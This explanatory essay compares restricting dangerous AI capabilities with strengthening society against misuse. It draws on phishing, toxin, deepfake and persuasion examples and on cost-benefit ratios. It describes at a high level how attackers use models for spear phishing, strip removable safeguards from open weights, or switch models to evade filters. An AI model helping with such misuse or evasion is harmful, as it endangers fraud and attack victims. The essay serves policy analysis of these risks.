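# Restricting dangerous AI capabilities or strengthening society against AI misuse

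## How AI misuse leads to harm and where it can be stopped

AI misuse is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. Examples include a fraudster having a chatbot write scam emails and a terrorist asking one for help with a pathogen. The term excludes accidents, incompetent use and cases in which an AI system acts against its user's wishes. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) uses nearly the same definition. Because people disagree about what counts as harmful, it considers only cases that large parts of society would condemn.

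AI models have capabilities that people can misuse, such as finding flaws in software or planning laboratory procedures. Governments and AI companies can respond in two broad ways. They can keep a dangerous capability out of a model or limit who can use it. Or they can prepare the rest of society, so that firms, hospitals and ordinary people suffer less harm whatever models are available. The choice is difficult partly because most of these capabilities are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a model that can write a convincing scam email can also write a good sales letter.

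### A phishing attack in five steps

Phishing means using deceptive messages to get people to give up passwords or other sensitive data. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one recipient. Suppose a criminal wants documents from an arms manufacturer. The criminal collects the names of its engineers, gives a language model each engineer's public posts, and asks for emails that seem to come from a colleague. One engineer follows a link in the email and types a password into a fake login page. The criminal uses the password to copy the documents and sells them to a foreign government.

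*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses a case much like this one to split the path from a model to its effects into five steps. The first is development, in which a company trains a model that can write fluent, persuasive text. The second is diffusion, in which the capability reaches users, including the criminal, perhaps through a public chatbot or an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download, run and alter. The third is use, in which the criminal generates and sends the emails. The fourth is initial harm, which occurs when the first part of the plan succeeds, here by gaining access to the files. The fifth is impact, which covers whatever follows from that access. For example, the foreign state might copy a weapon or learn how to exploit its weaknesses, and people might die as a result.

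The line between initial harm and impact is partly a matter of choice, as Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge, but it is still worth drawing because much can happen between the two. For example, if a fraud victim sends money to a criminal and the bank recalls it the same afternoon, the initial harm has almost no impact.

Models have been able to write phishing emails for some time. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 12% of recipients clicked the link in a control email, compared with 54% for both emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants judging AI-written spear phishing messages said they would open the link in 36.9% of 1,436 responses. The most heavily personalised messages scored 7.6 points higher for convincingness, on a 100-point scale, than the least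 personalised. The 36.9% figure measures stated intention, so it is not comparable with the 2024 click rates.

How criminals use this ability is less clear. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'*, reported that EvilTokens, a group that sells phishing as a service, increased its AI-enabled attacks by 1,380% in 2026. The security company Proofpoint (2026), in *2026: The Year of AI Slop*, found that email attackers' use of AI was much sloppier than the warnings had suggested. Both could be true, since a tool that makes messages nearly free to produce will lead to many careless ones, even if a few well-organised groups use it effectively.

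### What can be done before each step

Bernardi and colleagues call measures "capability-modifying" if they come before development or diffusion. Before development, a company can train the model to refuse certain requests, make its output easier to recognise as machine-written, or decide not to build a capability at all. Before diffusion, it can release the model in stages, or keep it on its own servers, where it can filter requests and close the accounts of customers who break the rules. A capability-modifying measure aimed at one dangerous ability is a capability-specific intervention.

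Phishing is hard to restrict without also blocking legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a phishing email reads much like an ordinary marketing email, so a filter that stops one will often stop the other. They call the balance between the misuse a restriction prevents and the legitimate use it blocks the misuse-use trade-off. A company that monitors an account over many requests has more evidence than a filter that checks a single email, and Anderljung and Hazell suggest investigating users who keep producing text suited to phishing.

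Measures at the three later steps are adaptation, which means changing society to reduce harm while the AI capabilities in circulation stay the same. Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy.

Avoidance measures come before use and make the harmful act harder or less attractive. The arms manufacturer can take its engineers' names and contact details off its website. A government can prosecute people who phish. Bernardi and colleagues class punishment as avoidance, even though it follows the crime, because the threat of it deters future offenders.

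Defence lowers the chance that the emails work once they have been sent. The manufacturer can train its staff, install software that warns of suspicious messages, and allow only a handful of people to open the most sensitive files, each time with a colleague's approval. It can also require multi-factor authentication, so that logging in takes a second proof of identity besides the password. None of these measures is specific to AI. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer*, AI has made phishing more effective and more widespread, but the defences remain largely the same and still help a great deal.

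Remedy comes after the initial harm and limits what follows from it. The manufacturer could have placed false documents among the real ones. Governments could also give the manufacturer's engineers reasons not to work for the foreign state, since stolen plans are often of little use without people who know how to carry them out. When the loss is money, speed matters most. In 2025 an FBI team took 3,900 actions against attempted thefts totaling more than $1.1 billion and froze $679 million (58%), according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

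Anderljung and Hazell divide interventions somewhat differently, into a "Misuse Chain" with three stages (modifying capabilities, mitigating harm, and responding to it). They count limits on physical ingredients, such as the chemicals for a toxin, as capability measures alongside limits on models, because an attacker needs both. Bernardi and colleagues treat denying an attacker such resources as avoidance. Their grouping is more useful for comparing action on models with action on society, because a chemical supplier can refuse an order whichever model the buyer consulted.

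Bernardi and colleagues compare this division to one in climate policy. Cutting emissions tackles the problem at its source, as capability-modifying measures do, while climate adaptation adjusts society to the warming that happens anyway. They cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. The comparison has limits because, as they note, AI's causal role in a harm is often far more indirect and unpredictable than that of emissions. AI misuse also differs from climate change in that criminals look for ways around new defences.

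### A simple model of expected harm

A short formula helps to show what each kind of measure does:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × average damage per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimates on this structure, but splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year.

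In a hypothetical year, criminals send 100,000 spear phishing emails to companies, one in 1,000 leads to a fraudulent payment, and each payment costs the victim $120,000. The expected harm is $12 million. Avoidance reduces the number of emails, defence reduces the share that succeed, and remedy reduces the loss from each payment. Halving any one of these saves $6 million. Restricting the AI model can reduce all three. Without the model's help, criminals take longer to write each email and so send fewer, the emails may be less convincing, and the criminals may have to settle for smaller companies.

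The $120,000 is roughly realistic for one kind of fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, in which criminals typically impersonate or take over a company's email account to divert payments. Reported losses were $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Phishing and spoofing accounted for 191,561 complaints and $216 million in reported losses, or about $1,100 per complaint. Complaints are a poor count of successful attacks, and many victims never report. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the damage depends heavily on what the criminal does after gaining access, when remedy can still limit it.

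Murray and colleagues assume that an attack must get through every step in a series, so they calculate its chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of getting through each step. In the invented example, one email in five might get past the spam filter, half of those recipients might click, one in ten of these might type in a password, and one password in ten might work without a second proof of identity, for an overall chance of one in 1,000. Halving the chance of getting through any single step halves the total, even at steps where the AI contributes nothing, such as multi-factor authentication, which a perfectly written email does not help an attacker get past.

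Criminals were phishing long before language models, so a model accounts for only part of the total harm described so far. Its contribution is called uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from the model compared with the other tools available. Uplift depends on who the person is. In the 2024 test, the AI emails did exactly as well as those of human experts, so the model would have saved an expert time without improving the emails. For a novice whose own emails would have done no better than the control message, the model would have raised the click rate from 12% to 54%. Researchers measure uplift directly with uplift studies, which compare how people perform a task with a model and without one, for instance with only an internet search.

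Murray and colleagues distinguish uplift in volume (more attempts), in efficacy (a higher chance of success) and in targets (the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims). They modelled nine types of cyberattack and estimated that the AI systems of late 2025 increased expected harm most for phishing by amateurs. No single factor drove the increase across all nine. These numbers are weak evidence because most came from a language model playing various cybersecurity experts. The nine human experts assessed only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, and estimated much larger increases. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

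A perfect restriction on models would remove the extra harm that AI makes possible, but not the harm people could already do without it. A company that confirms every large payment by telephone stops frauds written by humans as well as those written by AI. But a handful of AI developers can apply a restriction, while telephone confirmation has to become a habit in every company that makes payments.

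One weakness of the formula is that its terms affect each other. If fewer emails succeed, some criminals will give up, but others will send more, which is cheap. Anderljung and Hazell put the price of 750 words from a commercial model at $0.002 in 2023. The formula also leaves out how a model reaches its users. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) therefore adds a factor for the conditions of release and sums over the pathways to harm, so the same model can have a different expected harm behind a company's filters than as a free download.

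### Two questions in one contrast

The contrast between restricting capabilities and strengthening society mixes two questions: whether a measure acts on the model (or access to it) or on society, and whether it addresses one threat or many. People tend to confuse the two because the best-known restrictions on models are narrow and "resilience" sounds broad, but there are narrow and broad measures of both kinds.

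| | One threat | Many threats |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the model or on access to it | A classifier that blocks dangerous biology requests | Monitoring of all traffic to a model for signs of misuse |
| Acts on society | Screening of DNA orders | Backups and emergency response |

The safety classifier in the first cell is a separate AI system that detects dangerous requests and answers, then blocks or redirects them. In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check each requested sequence for dangerous genetic material before producing it. Both are aimed at biological weapons, but only the classifier restricts how people use the AI model. Monitoring can identify someone committing fraud as easily as someone planning a poisoning. Offline backups let a hospital restore its records after a ransomware attack or a fire.

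Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise state in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, that measures to build resilience can target a specific risk or apply across many. General resilience here means society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to many sorts of harm, including unforeseen ones. Training staff to spot phishing is adaptation to one threat, while a bank's ability to freeze stolen money within hours is closer to general resilience because it works against almost any fraud.

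Some measures fit more than one category. Multi-factor authentication helps against phishing and against passwords leaked in unrelated breaches. Adding a hidden marker to machine-written text changes the model, but the marker has no effect until an email provider checks for it. Bernardi and colleagues classify staged release as a limit on diffusion, but recommend it because it gives society time to adapt.

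The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a tension within resilience between coping, which preserves a system as it was, and adapting, which may change it. A company that restores its files after an intrusion through a phishing email has coped, but if its staff still log in with only a password, the same email can work again.

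## When restricting a capability is worth its cost

Restricting a capability is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the legitimate use it blocks. Anderljung and Hazell proposed two ratios for estimating this misuse-use trade-off and set out three conditions that strengthen the case for a restriction.

A restriction's downsides go beyond the requests it blocks. For example, if AI companies keep academics away from their best models for fear of misuse, outsiders will find fewer of the models' flaws. Restrictions can also have wider benefits. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that, without companies' spending on spam filters and similar tools, people would see 300 times as much spam, which would make email far less useful to everyone.

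### The value ratio and the targetedness ratio

The value ratio compares the harm from all misuses of a capability with the benefit from all its legitimate uses:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm per misuse ÷ average value per use)

Above 1, the capability does more harm than good. The targetedness ratio describes a particular restriction, and measures how well it hits misuse while sparing everything else:

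targetedness ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The effect terms matter because a refusal hinders some people more than others. A student who is refused may spend five minutes finding the answer in a textbook, while a would-be poisoner with no training may have no other way to get it.

Anderljung and Hazell's verbal definition of the targetedness ratio is the inverse of their equation. They must have intended the equation, since they describe a high ratio as desirable.

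Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm a restriction prevents divided by the value of the legitimate use it blocks. A result above 1 means the restriction does more good than harm, before counting the cost of building and running it.

### A worked example

Suppose people use a model for legitimate writing a million times a year and each use is worth $10, for a total of $10 million. Criminals misuse it 100 times a year, and each misuse costs victims $50,000, for a total of $5 million. The value ratio (harm divided by benefit) is 0.5, so banning the capability outright would be a mistake.

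A narrow filter stops 90% of the misuse and 2% of the legitimate use. It prevents $4.5 million of harm and costs $0.2 million in lost use, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 22.5. A broad filter that prevents the same harm but blocks 30% of the legitimate use costs $3 million, which lowers the score to 1.5.

Now suppose banks get better at recalling stolen payments, which halves the harm per misuse to $25,000. The broad filter then prevents $2.25 million of harm but still costs $3 million, so it is no longer worthwhile.

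| | Harm prevented | Legitimate use lost | Score | Score if resilience halves the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | $4.5 million | $0.2 million | 22.5 | 11.25 |
| Broad filter | $4.5 million | $3 million | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Complete ban | $5 million | $10 million | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The broad filter breaks even when each misuse costs about $33,000. Society withstands some kinds of misuse much better than others, so the same filter can be worthwhile for one capability but not another. Any decision about which capabilities to restrict should therefore consider estimates of society's robustness.

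Even the narrow filter mostly blocks legitimate requests, which make up 20,000 of the 20,090 it blocks each year. It is still a very good filter, because one misuse does as much damage as 5,000 ordinary uses do good. A company that judged it by the share of refusals that were correct would wrongly scrap it.

The score is also of little help in choosing among several filters. A filter that stopped 10% of misuse and 0.1% of legitimate use would score 50, but its net benefit would be $490,000, compared with $4.3 million for the narrow filter. When choosing between restrictions, it is better to subtract the costs from the benefits than to divide one by the other.

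Companies have measured false positives for some deployed classifiers, but nobody has a good count of misuses. *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that criminals often conceal fraud, and that reports do not always specify which model the criminals used or how well existing defences worked. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most organisations do not even list the possible misuses systematically. Until better figures exist, the ratios are more useful for organising an argument than for settling it.

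### Why restrictions are often blunt

A restriction on a model applies early, when the company knows little about what the user will do. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of someone asking for the most effective ways to hack a network, who might be a criminal or a security professional looking for weaknesses to fix. A bank that sees a suspicious transfer, or a police officer with a complaint from a victim, has much more information.

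Early filters made odd mistakes as a result. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Anderljung and Hazell point out in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that a rule against any text about violence would stop a model from discussing many novels. They recommend measures that act later wherever those are sufficient.

Keeping a capability out of a model altogether can be even blunter. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, gives the example of coding, which is highly valuable to ordinary users but also useful for cyberattacks.

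Restrictions block some defensive uses. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns of an "offensive overhang", in which a few governments or companies have the latest cyber capabilities and most defenders do not. If one of these governments or companies attacks, or a hostile state steals its model, the defenders will be less prepared. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported that some cybersecurity researchers were leaving heavily restricted American models for open ones, including Chinese models. This is thin evidence of how common the problem is, but it suggests a complication in the ratios. Blocking a defender loses the value of that use and may also increase the harm from every attack the defender would have stopped.

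Some measures avoid most of these drawbacks because they block nothing. One is the provenance mark, a signal in a text or image that shows which system, or sometimes which user, produced it. A developer can mark text by making a model slightly more likely to choose certain words. Readers will not notice the pattern, but a detector can find it in a long enough passage. The mark takes almost nothing away from honest users. It does not prevent misuse by itself, but it lets a social media platform label a fake photograph, or helps the police find out who made it. Criminals may be able to remove the mark, however, for instance by having another model paraphrase a marked text.

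Anderljung and Hazell add that detection often works best when its details are secret. Drivers who know where the speed cameras are, for example, will slow down only there. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check how often the system flags innocent people.

### Three conditions that favour restriction

Precise estimates are rarely available, so Anderljung and Hazell describe three circumstances in which restricting a capability is more likely to be justified. Not all three have to hold.

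Restricting a capability can be worth its cost when later measures are not sufficient. Nuclear weapons are an example. A nuclear strike is difficult to defend against, and missile defences may make a confrontation more likely, so governments try to keep the weapons from spreading.

**The harm is large.** Sometimes the harm exceeds the benefits, as with DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from people in photographs. Blocking legitimate uses of such a tool isn't much of a concern. In other cases the benefits are greater overall, but the worst misuse would be severe. For a drug discovery model that could also design poisons, for example, it makes sense to put a lot of resources into a precise restriction.

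**Legitimate use is little affected.** Provenance marks meet this condition, as can filters that judge a user's behaviour over many requests.

Society already restricts some capabilities on similar grounds. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers ingredients as well as finished weapons, and commercial drones come with software that makes them hover at the edge of forbidden airspace.

### Toxins, fake images and phishing

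Anderljung and Hazell apply their framework to three cases, and support some restriction in each, though of different kinds.

Models that predict toxins have the strongest case for restriction. In 2021, two researchers modified a drug discovery model to look for poisonous molecules. Within hours it had listed more than 40,000, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. An attacker could strike almost anywhere, and punishing them afterwards wouldn't help the victims. Anderljung and Hazell suggest keeping such models on the developer's servers, filtering out highly toxic compounds, logging what users receive, and letting researchers who work on countermeasures apply for an exemption. The 2021 researchers used public data and software, so a determined person could still train such a model, but fewer people would be able to cause harm. Anderljung and Hazell still think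 measures outside AI, such as having chemical suppliers screen orders, probably matter more.

They are sceptical of filtering users' prompts to prevent harmful images. A filter may miss a violent scene that the user describes indirectly, yet reject a harmless phrase such as "breast stroke". They expect such filters to block many more harmless prompts than harmful ones. As the worked example shows, a filter like this could still be justified, but only if each image it stopped would have been very harmful. They prefer invisible watermarks and detectors that can trace an image to the model that made it, so that platforms can label or remove it. They also want developers to have such detection ready before releasing a model widely.

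The case for blocking requests is weakest for spear phishing, because the emails look so much like legitimate ones. Detecting AI-written text was also unreliable in 2023, when a classifier released by OpenAI caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that the most effective measures may be better systems for spotting suspicious emails, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Such systems would keep working if criminals moved to an unrestricted model.

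### Rare catastrophes and disputed values

Expected harm is a poor guide when most of it comes from an event that has never happened. Suppose the model in the worked example also creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that costs $10 billion. This adds $10 million to the expected annual harm, twice as much as all the fraud. If the broad filter also stops 90% of this risk, its score rises from 1.5 to 4.5. But if the chance is 1 in 100,000, the score barely rises above 1.5. Ten years without an attack would be very likely in both cases (99% and 99.99%), so we couldn't tell from experience which estimate was right.

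Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that the total risk from a model is difficult to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little evidence to learn from. But leaving catastrophes out of the assessment would understate the risk. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and government institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical terror attack that uses AI as a credible concern. Whether to restrict a capability will often depend on how much a government is willing to give up to reduce a danger whose probability it does not know.

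People also disagree about what counts as harm and how much weight to give it. Anderljung and Hazell try to keep to clear cases, but their discussion of American limits on chip exports to China shows how hard that is, since the limits target what the US government considers misuse. Even when everyone agrees that something is wrong, there may be no sensible way to put a dollar value on the harm, such as the harm a fake nude photograph does to the person in it. That person may also never have used the model, so the benefits and the harm go to different people.

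AI companies currently make many of these judgements themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that most companies' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous AI behaviour, while only a minority cover harms such as child sexual exploitation. Under Meta's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company weighs benefits as well as risks when a model falls below the "critical" threshold. This is reasonable in principle, but a company earns money from legitimate use and usually bears only part of the harm from misuse. It may therefore reject a restriction that would benefit society as a whole.

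### Attackers who switch to another model

A filter prevents harm only if the people it blocks cannot get the same help elsewhere. In the worked example, suppose half the criminals stopped by the broad filter switch to another model and do just as much damage. The filter then prevents $2.25 million of harm and its score falls to 0.75, as it did when the banks improved. But legitimate users can switch too. If three-quarters of those blocked find an equally good free substitute, the lost use falls to $0.75 million and the score rises to 3.

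Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the time each group takes to find an adequate substitute for a withheld model as random. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate λ per year, the probability that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). The baseline assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, the attackers would have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute, and the defenders 50%. On these assumptions, withholding the model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders.

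The developer may still have reason to restrict the model, because a restriction keeps working against opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy but rarely go looking for another. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access did best in 18.3% of them, and releasing the weights with removable safeguards did best in 43.6%. Experts can remove those safeguards, but opportunists may not bother. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Controlled access did best in 7.7% of cases with a narrower range and 32.3% with a wider one. Commey's model is most useful for showing what a developer would need to measure, especially how quickly each group can find a substitute.

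### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the extra risk that a model creates compared with some baseline, such as the tools that people already have. It is closely related to uplift, but it concerns the risk to society rather than the help that one person receives. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
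2. Establish how much risk exists without the model.
3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that most current evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. One method for doing so, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), is to first estimate each step of a scenario without language models, using historical frequencies and past incidents, and then estimate what the models add.

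In one of two case studies, Kapoor and colleagues judged in February 2024 that open-weight models posed a low marginal risk for finding software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known evidence that criminals had used open-weight models successfully for this purpose. The judgement assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, and it should not be applied to the much stronger models of 2026.

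They found that open-weight models posed a considerable marginal risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but these models made it much easier for non-experts to target a specific person, and there were already victims. They recommended acting against models tailored to this purpose and against the distribution of the images, rather than trying to stop image models from spreading, because many could already run on a phone or laptop. A large marginal risk is therefore a reason to act, but a general restriction on the capability may not be the best action.

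Marginal risk is also only one side of the misuse-use trade-off. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks and cannot account for kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that marginal risk should be expressed in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks.

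The choice of baseline can change whether a restriction seems worth its cost. A developer can compare a new model with the world before modern AI, or with the most dangerous models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers don't consistently specify which they use. Suppose each of ten successive models adds 5% to the expected harm that existed just before its release. Each increase looks small, but together they raise expected harm by 63%. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. The *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) call it a slippery slope for developers to judge new open-weight releases against their own earlier ones.

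The forum post *marginal risk is bs* goes further and rejects the whole idea of marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. It gives the example of a virus laboratory so insecure that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month, which would not be acceptable just because other laboratories were equally careless. This is a good objection to using marginal risk to justify building dangerous systems, but it is less persuasive against using it to choose between safety measures, because a government with limited money still needs to know how much harm each measure would prevent.

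Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen companies with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to how risky their models were relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

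That last judgement is hard to make. For the risk of misuse to stay the same, criminals would have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely. They also compare the reasoning to aviation, where no airline could expect to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

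OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) keeps the Preparedness Framework, which contains this clause, as the foundation of the company's approach. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic also now publishes regular risk reports. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these reports are meant to be candid about a model's absolute risk even when its marginal risk is small.

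## Why society withstands some capabilities better than others

As the worked example showed, the value of a restriction depends on how much damage each misuse does. That damage depends partly on a society's robustness, which is how well it keeps harm low once people can use a given capability. Five factors explain much of why robustness differs between capabilities.

### Five factors

Some attacks include steps that a model cannot perform, and each of these steps gives other people a chance to stop the attack. A chatbot can write a good argument for a candidate, but it can't make voters read it. Someone planning a biological attack still has to get materials and do laboratory work. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate, however, needs only a photograph and an app.

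Defenders can sometimes use the same capability as attackers. A model that finds flaws in software also helps the software's owner fix them. Biology may be less favourable to defenders. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a weaker one. Being able to make fake nudes does not protect the people depicted in them.

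Society's resilience also depends on how quickly defences can reach the people who need them. An email provider can update its spam filter for every customer at once, while a hospital may take years to replace its old computers.

The size of the worst single event matters, as does whether anyone can reverse it. Fraud usually consists of many separate losses, so banks can learn from the early cases, and they can sometimes return the money. A pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone had learned much from it.

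Finally, the threat of punishment deters attackers only if they expect to get caught and care about the consequences. A student who makes fake nudes of classmates is often easy to identify, but police may be unable to arrest a fraudster on another continent, and a terrorist who is willing to die is hard to deter.

### How investment changes the offence-defence balance

The second and third factors are part of the larger question of whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) showed that this balance can change as both sides invest more, even if they increase their investment at the same rate.

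One of their examples concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender has then found a share D ÷ N of all the flaws, so each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (N − D) ÷ N of being one the defender missed. The expected number of zero days is therefore:

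zero days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the defender finds | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 45 |

When attackers and defenders both get better tools for finding software flaws, attackers benefit at first, because each side finds only a few flaws and they are mostly different ones. Once both sides can find nearly all the flaws, attackers have little left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling". Progress in AI could therefore make software less safe for a while and safer later.

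The last row shows what happens if only the attacker improves. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), the theory matters in practice only if companies invest in defence, which many will do late or not at all.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, and that a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone still has to write and install a fix. But two sides that use similar AI tools will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender by leaving fewer zero days than the formula predicts.

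Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a defender with enough troops can cover the whole border. They identified four conditions that together produce it:

1. A defender who fully covers a weak point stops the attack there.
2. With enough investment, the defender can cover every weak point.
3. With less investment, the attacker can find a gap.
4. The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, but one breakthrough is enough to do real damage.

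Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target. If the attacker fires 10 missiles and the defender fires 10 interceptors, two missiles get through on average. If each side fires 100, 20 get through, so more investment on both sides helps the attacker.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing, pathogens and terrorism for later work. Phishing seems to fit the pattern poorly, because criminals can invent a new story once people have learned to recognise the old one, so defenders can never fix every weak point.

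*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that the phrase "offence-defence balance" can refer to how tempting it is to attack, how difficult an attack is, or how much damage results. These can move in different directions. For example, AI could make break-ins more common while better backups make each one less harmful.

The forum post *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies have no fixed offense-defense balance and that their effects depend largely on strategy and politics. This is a fair warning against permanently labelling a capability "offensive", but it applies less to Garfinkel and Dafoe, who define a balance only for a particular goal, form of conflict and set of actors. The post also concedes that unusual features of AI and biotechnology make some investment in defensive technology very promising.

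### Five kinds of misuse compared

The table applies the five factors to political persuasion, fraud, sexual image abuse, software exploitation and biological weapons. The entries are rough judgements, as of December 2026, for a rich country with working banks and courts.

| | Steps the model cannot perform | Do defenders gain? | Speed of defences | Worst single event | Detection and punishment |
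|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion | Getting people to take part | Yes, opponents can use the same models | Fast for audits of chatbots, slow for public habits | A manipulated result in a close election, hard to reverse | Audits can expose a biased chatbot, but most persuasion is legal |
| Fraud | Collecting and hiding the money | Partly, through better detection | Fast at a single bank, slow across all firms | Usually limited, sometimes reversible | Poor when criminals are abroad |
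| Sexual image abuse | Almost none | Very little | Removal can be quick but comes after the harm begins | Severe for the victim, never fully reversible | Good if the offender knows the victim, poor otherwise |
| Software exploitation | Fewer as models improve | Yes, owners can find and fix the same flaws | Fixes are often quick to write and slow to install | Very large, mostly repairable | Difficult across borders |
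| Biological weapons | Obtaining materials and doing laboratory work | Partly | Often months or years | A pandemic, irreversible | Hard to deter some attackers |

Adding these entries up into a score would be a mistake. Biological weapons rate fairly well in the first column because so much of the work happens outside the model, but the worst event is so bad that this may not be enough. Sexual image abuse rates badly in almost every column, even though no single case threatens a whole society.

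### Persuasion in a single conversation

Political persuasion is a useful test of the first factor because AI models are now extremely good at the part of it they can do. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

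The humans had strong incentives. The best could win £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, spent about eight paid hours on research. The AI still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
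| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37.

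The accuracy of the claims seemed to matter much less. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when the other side was making things up. This weakens the case for defences that rely on voters to spot falsehoods.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting each person give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

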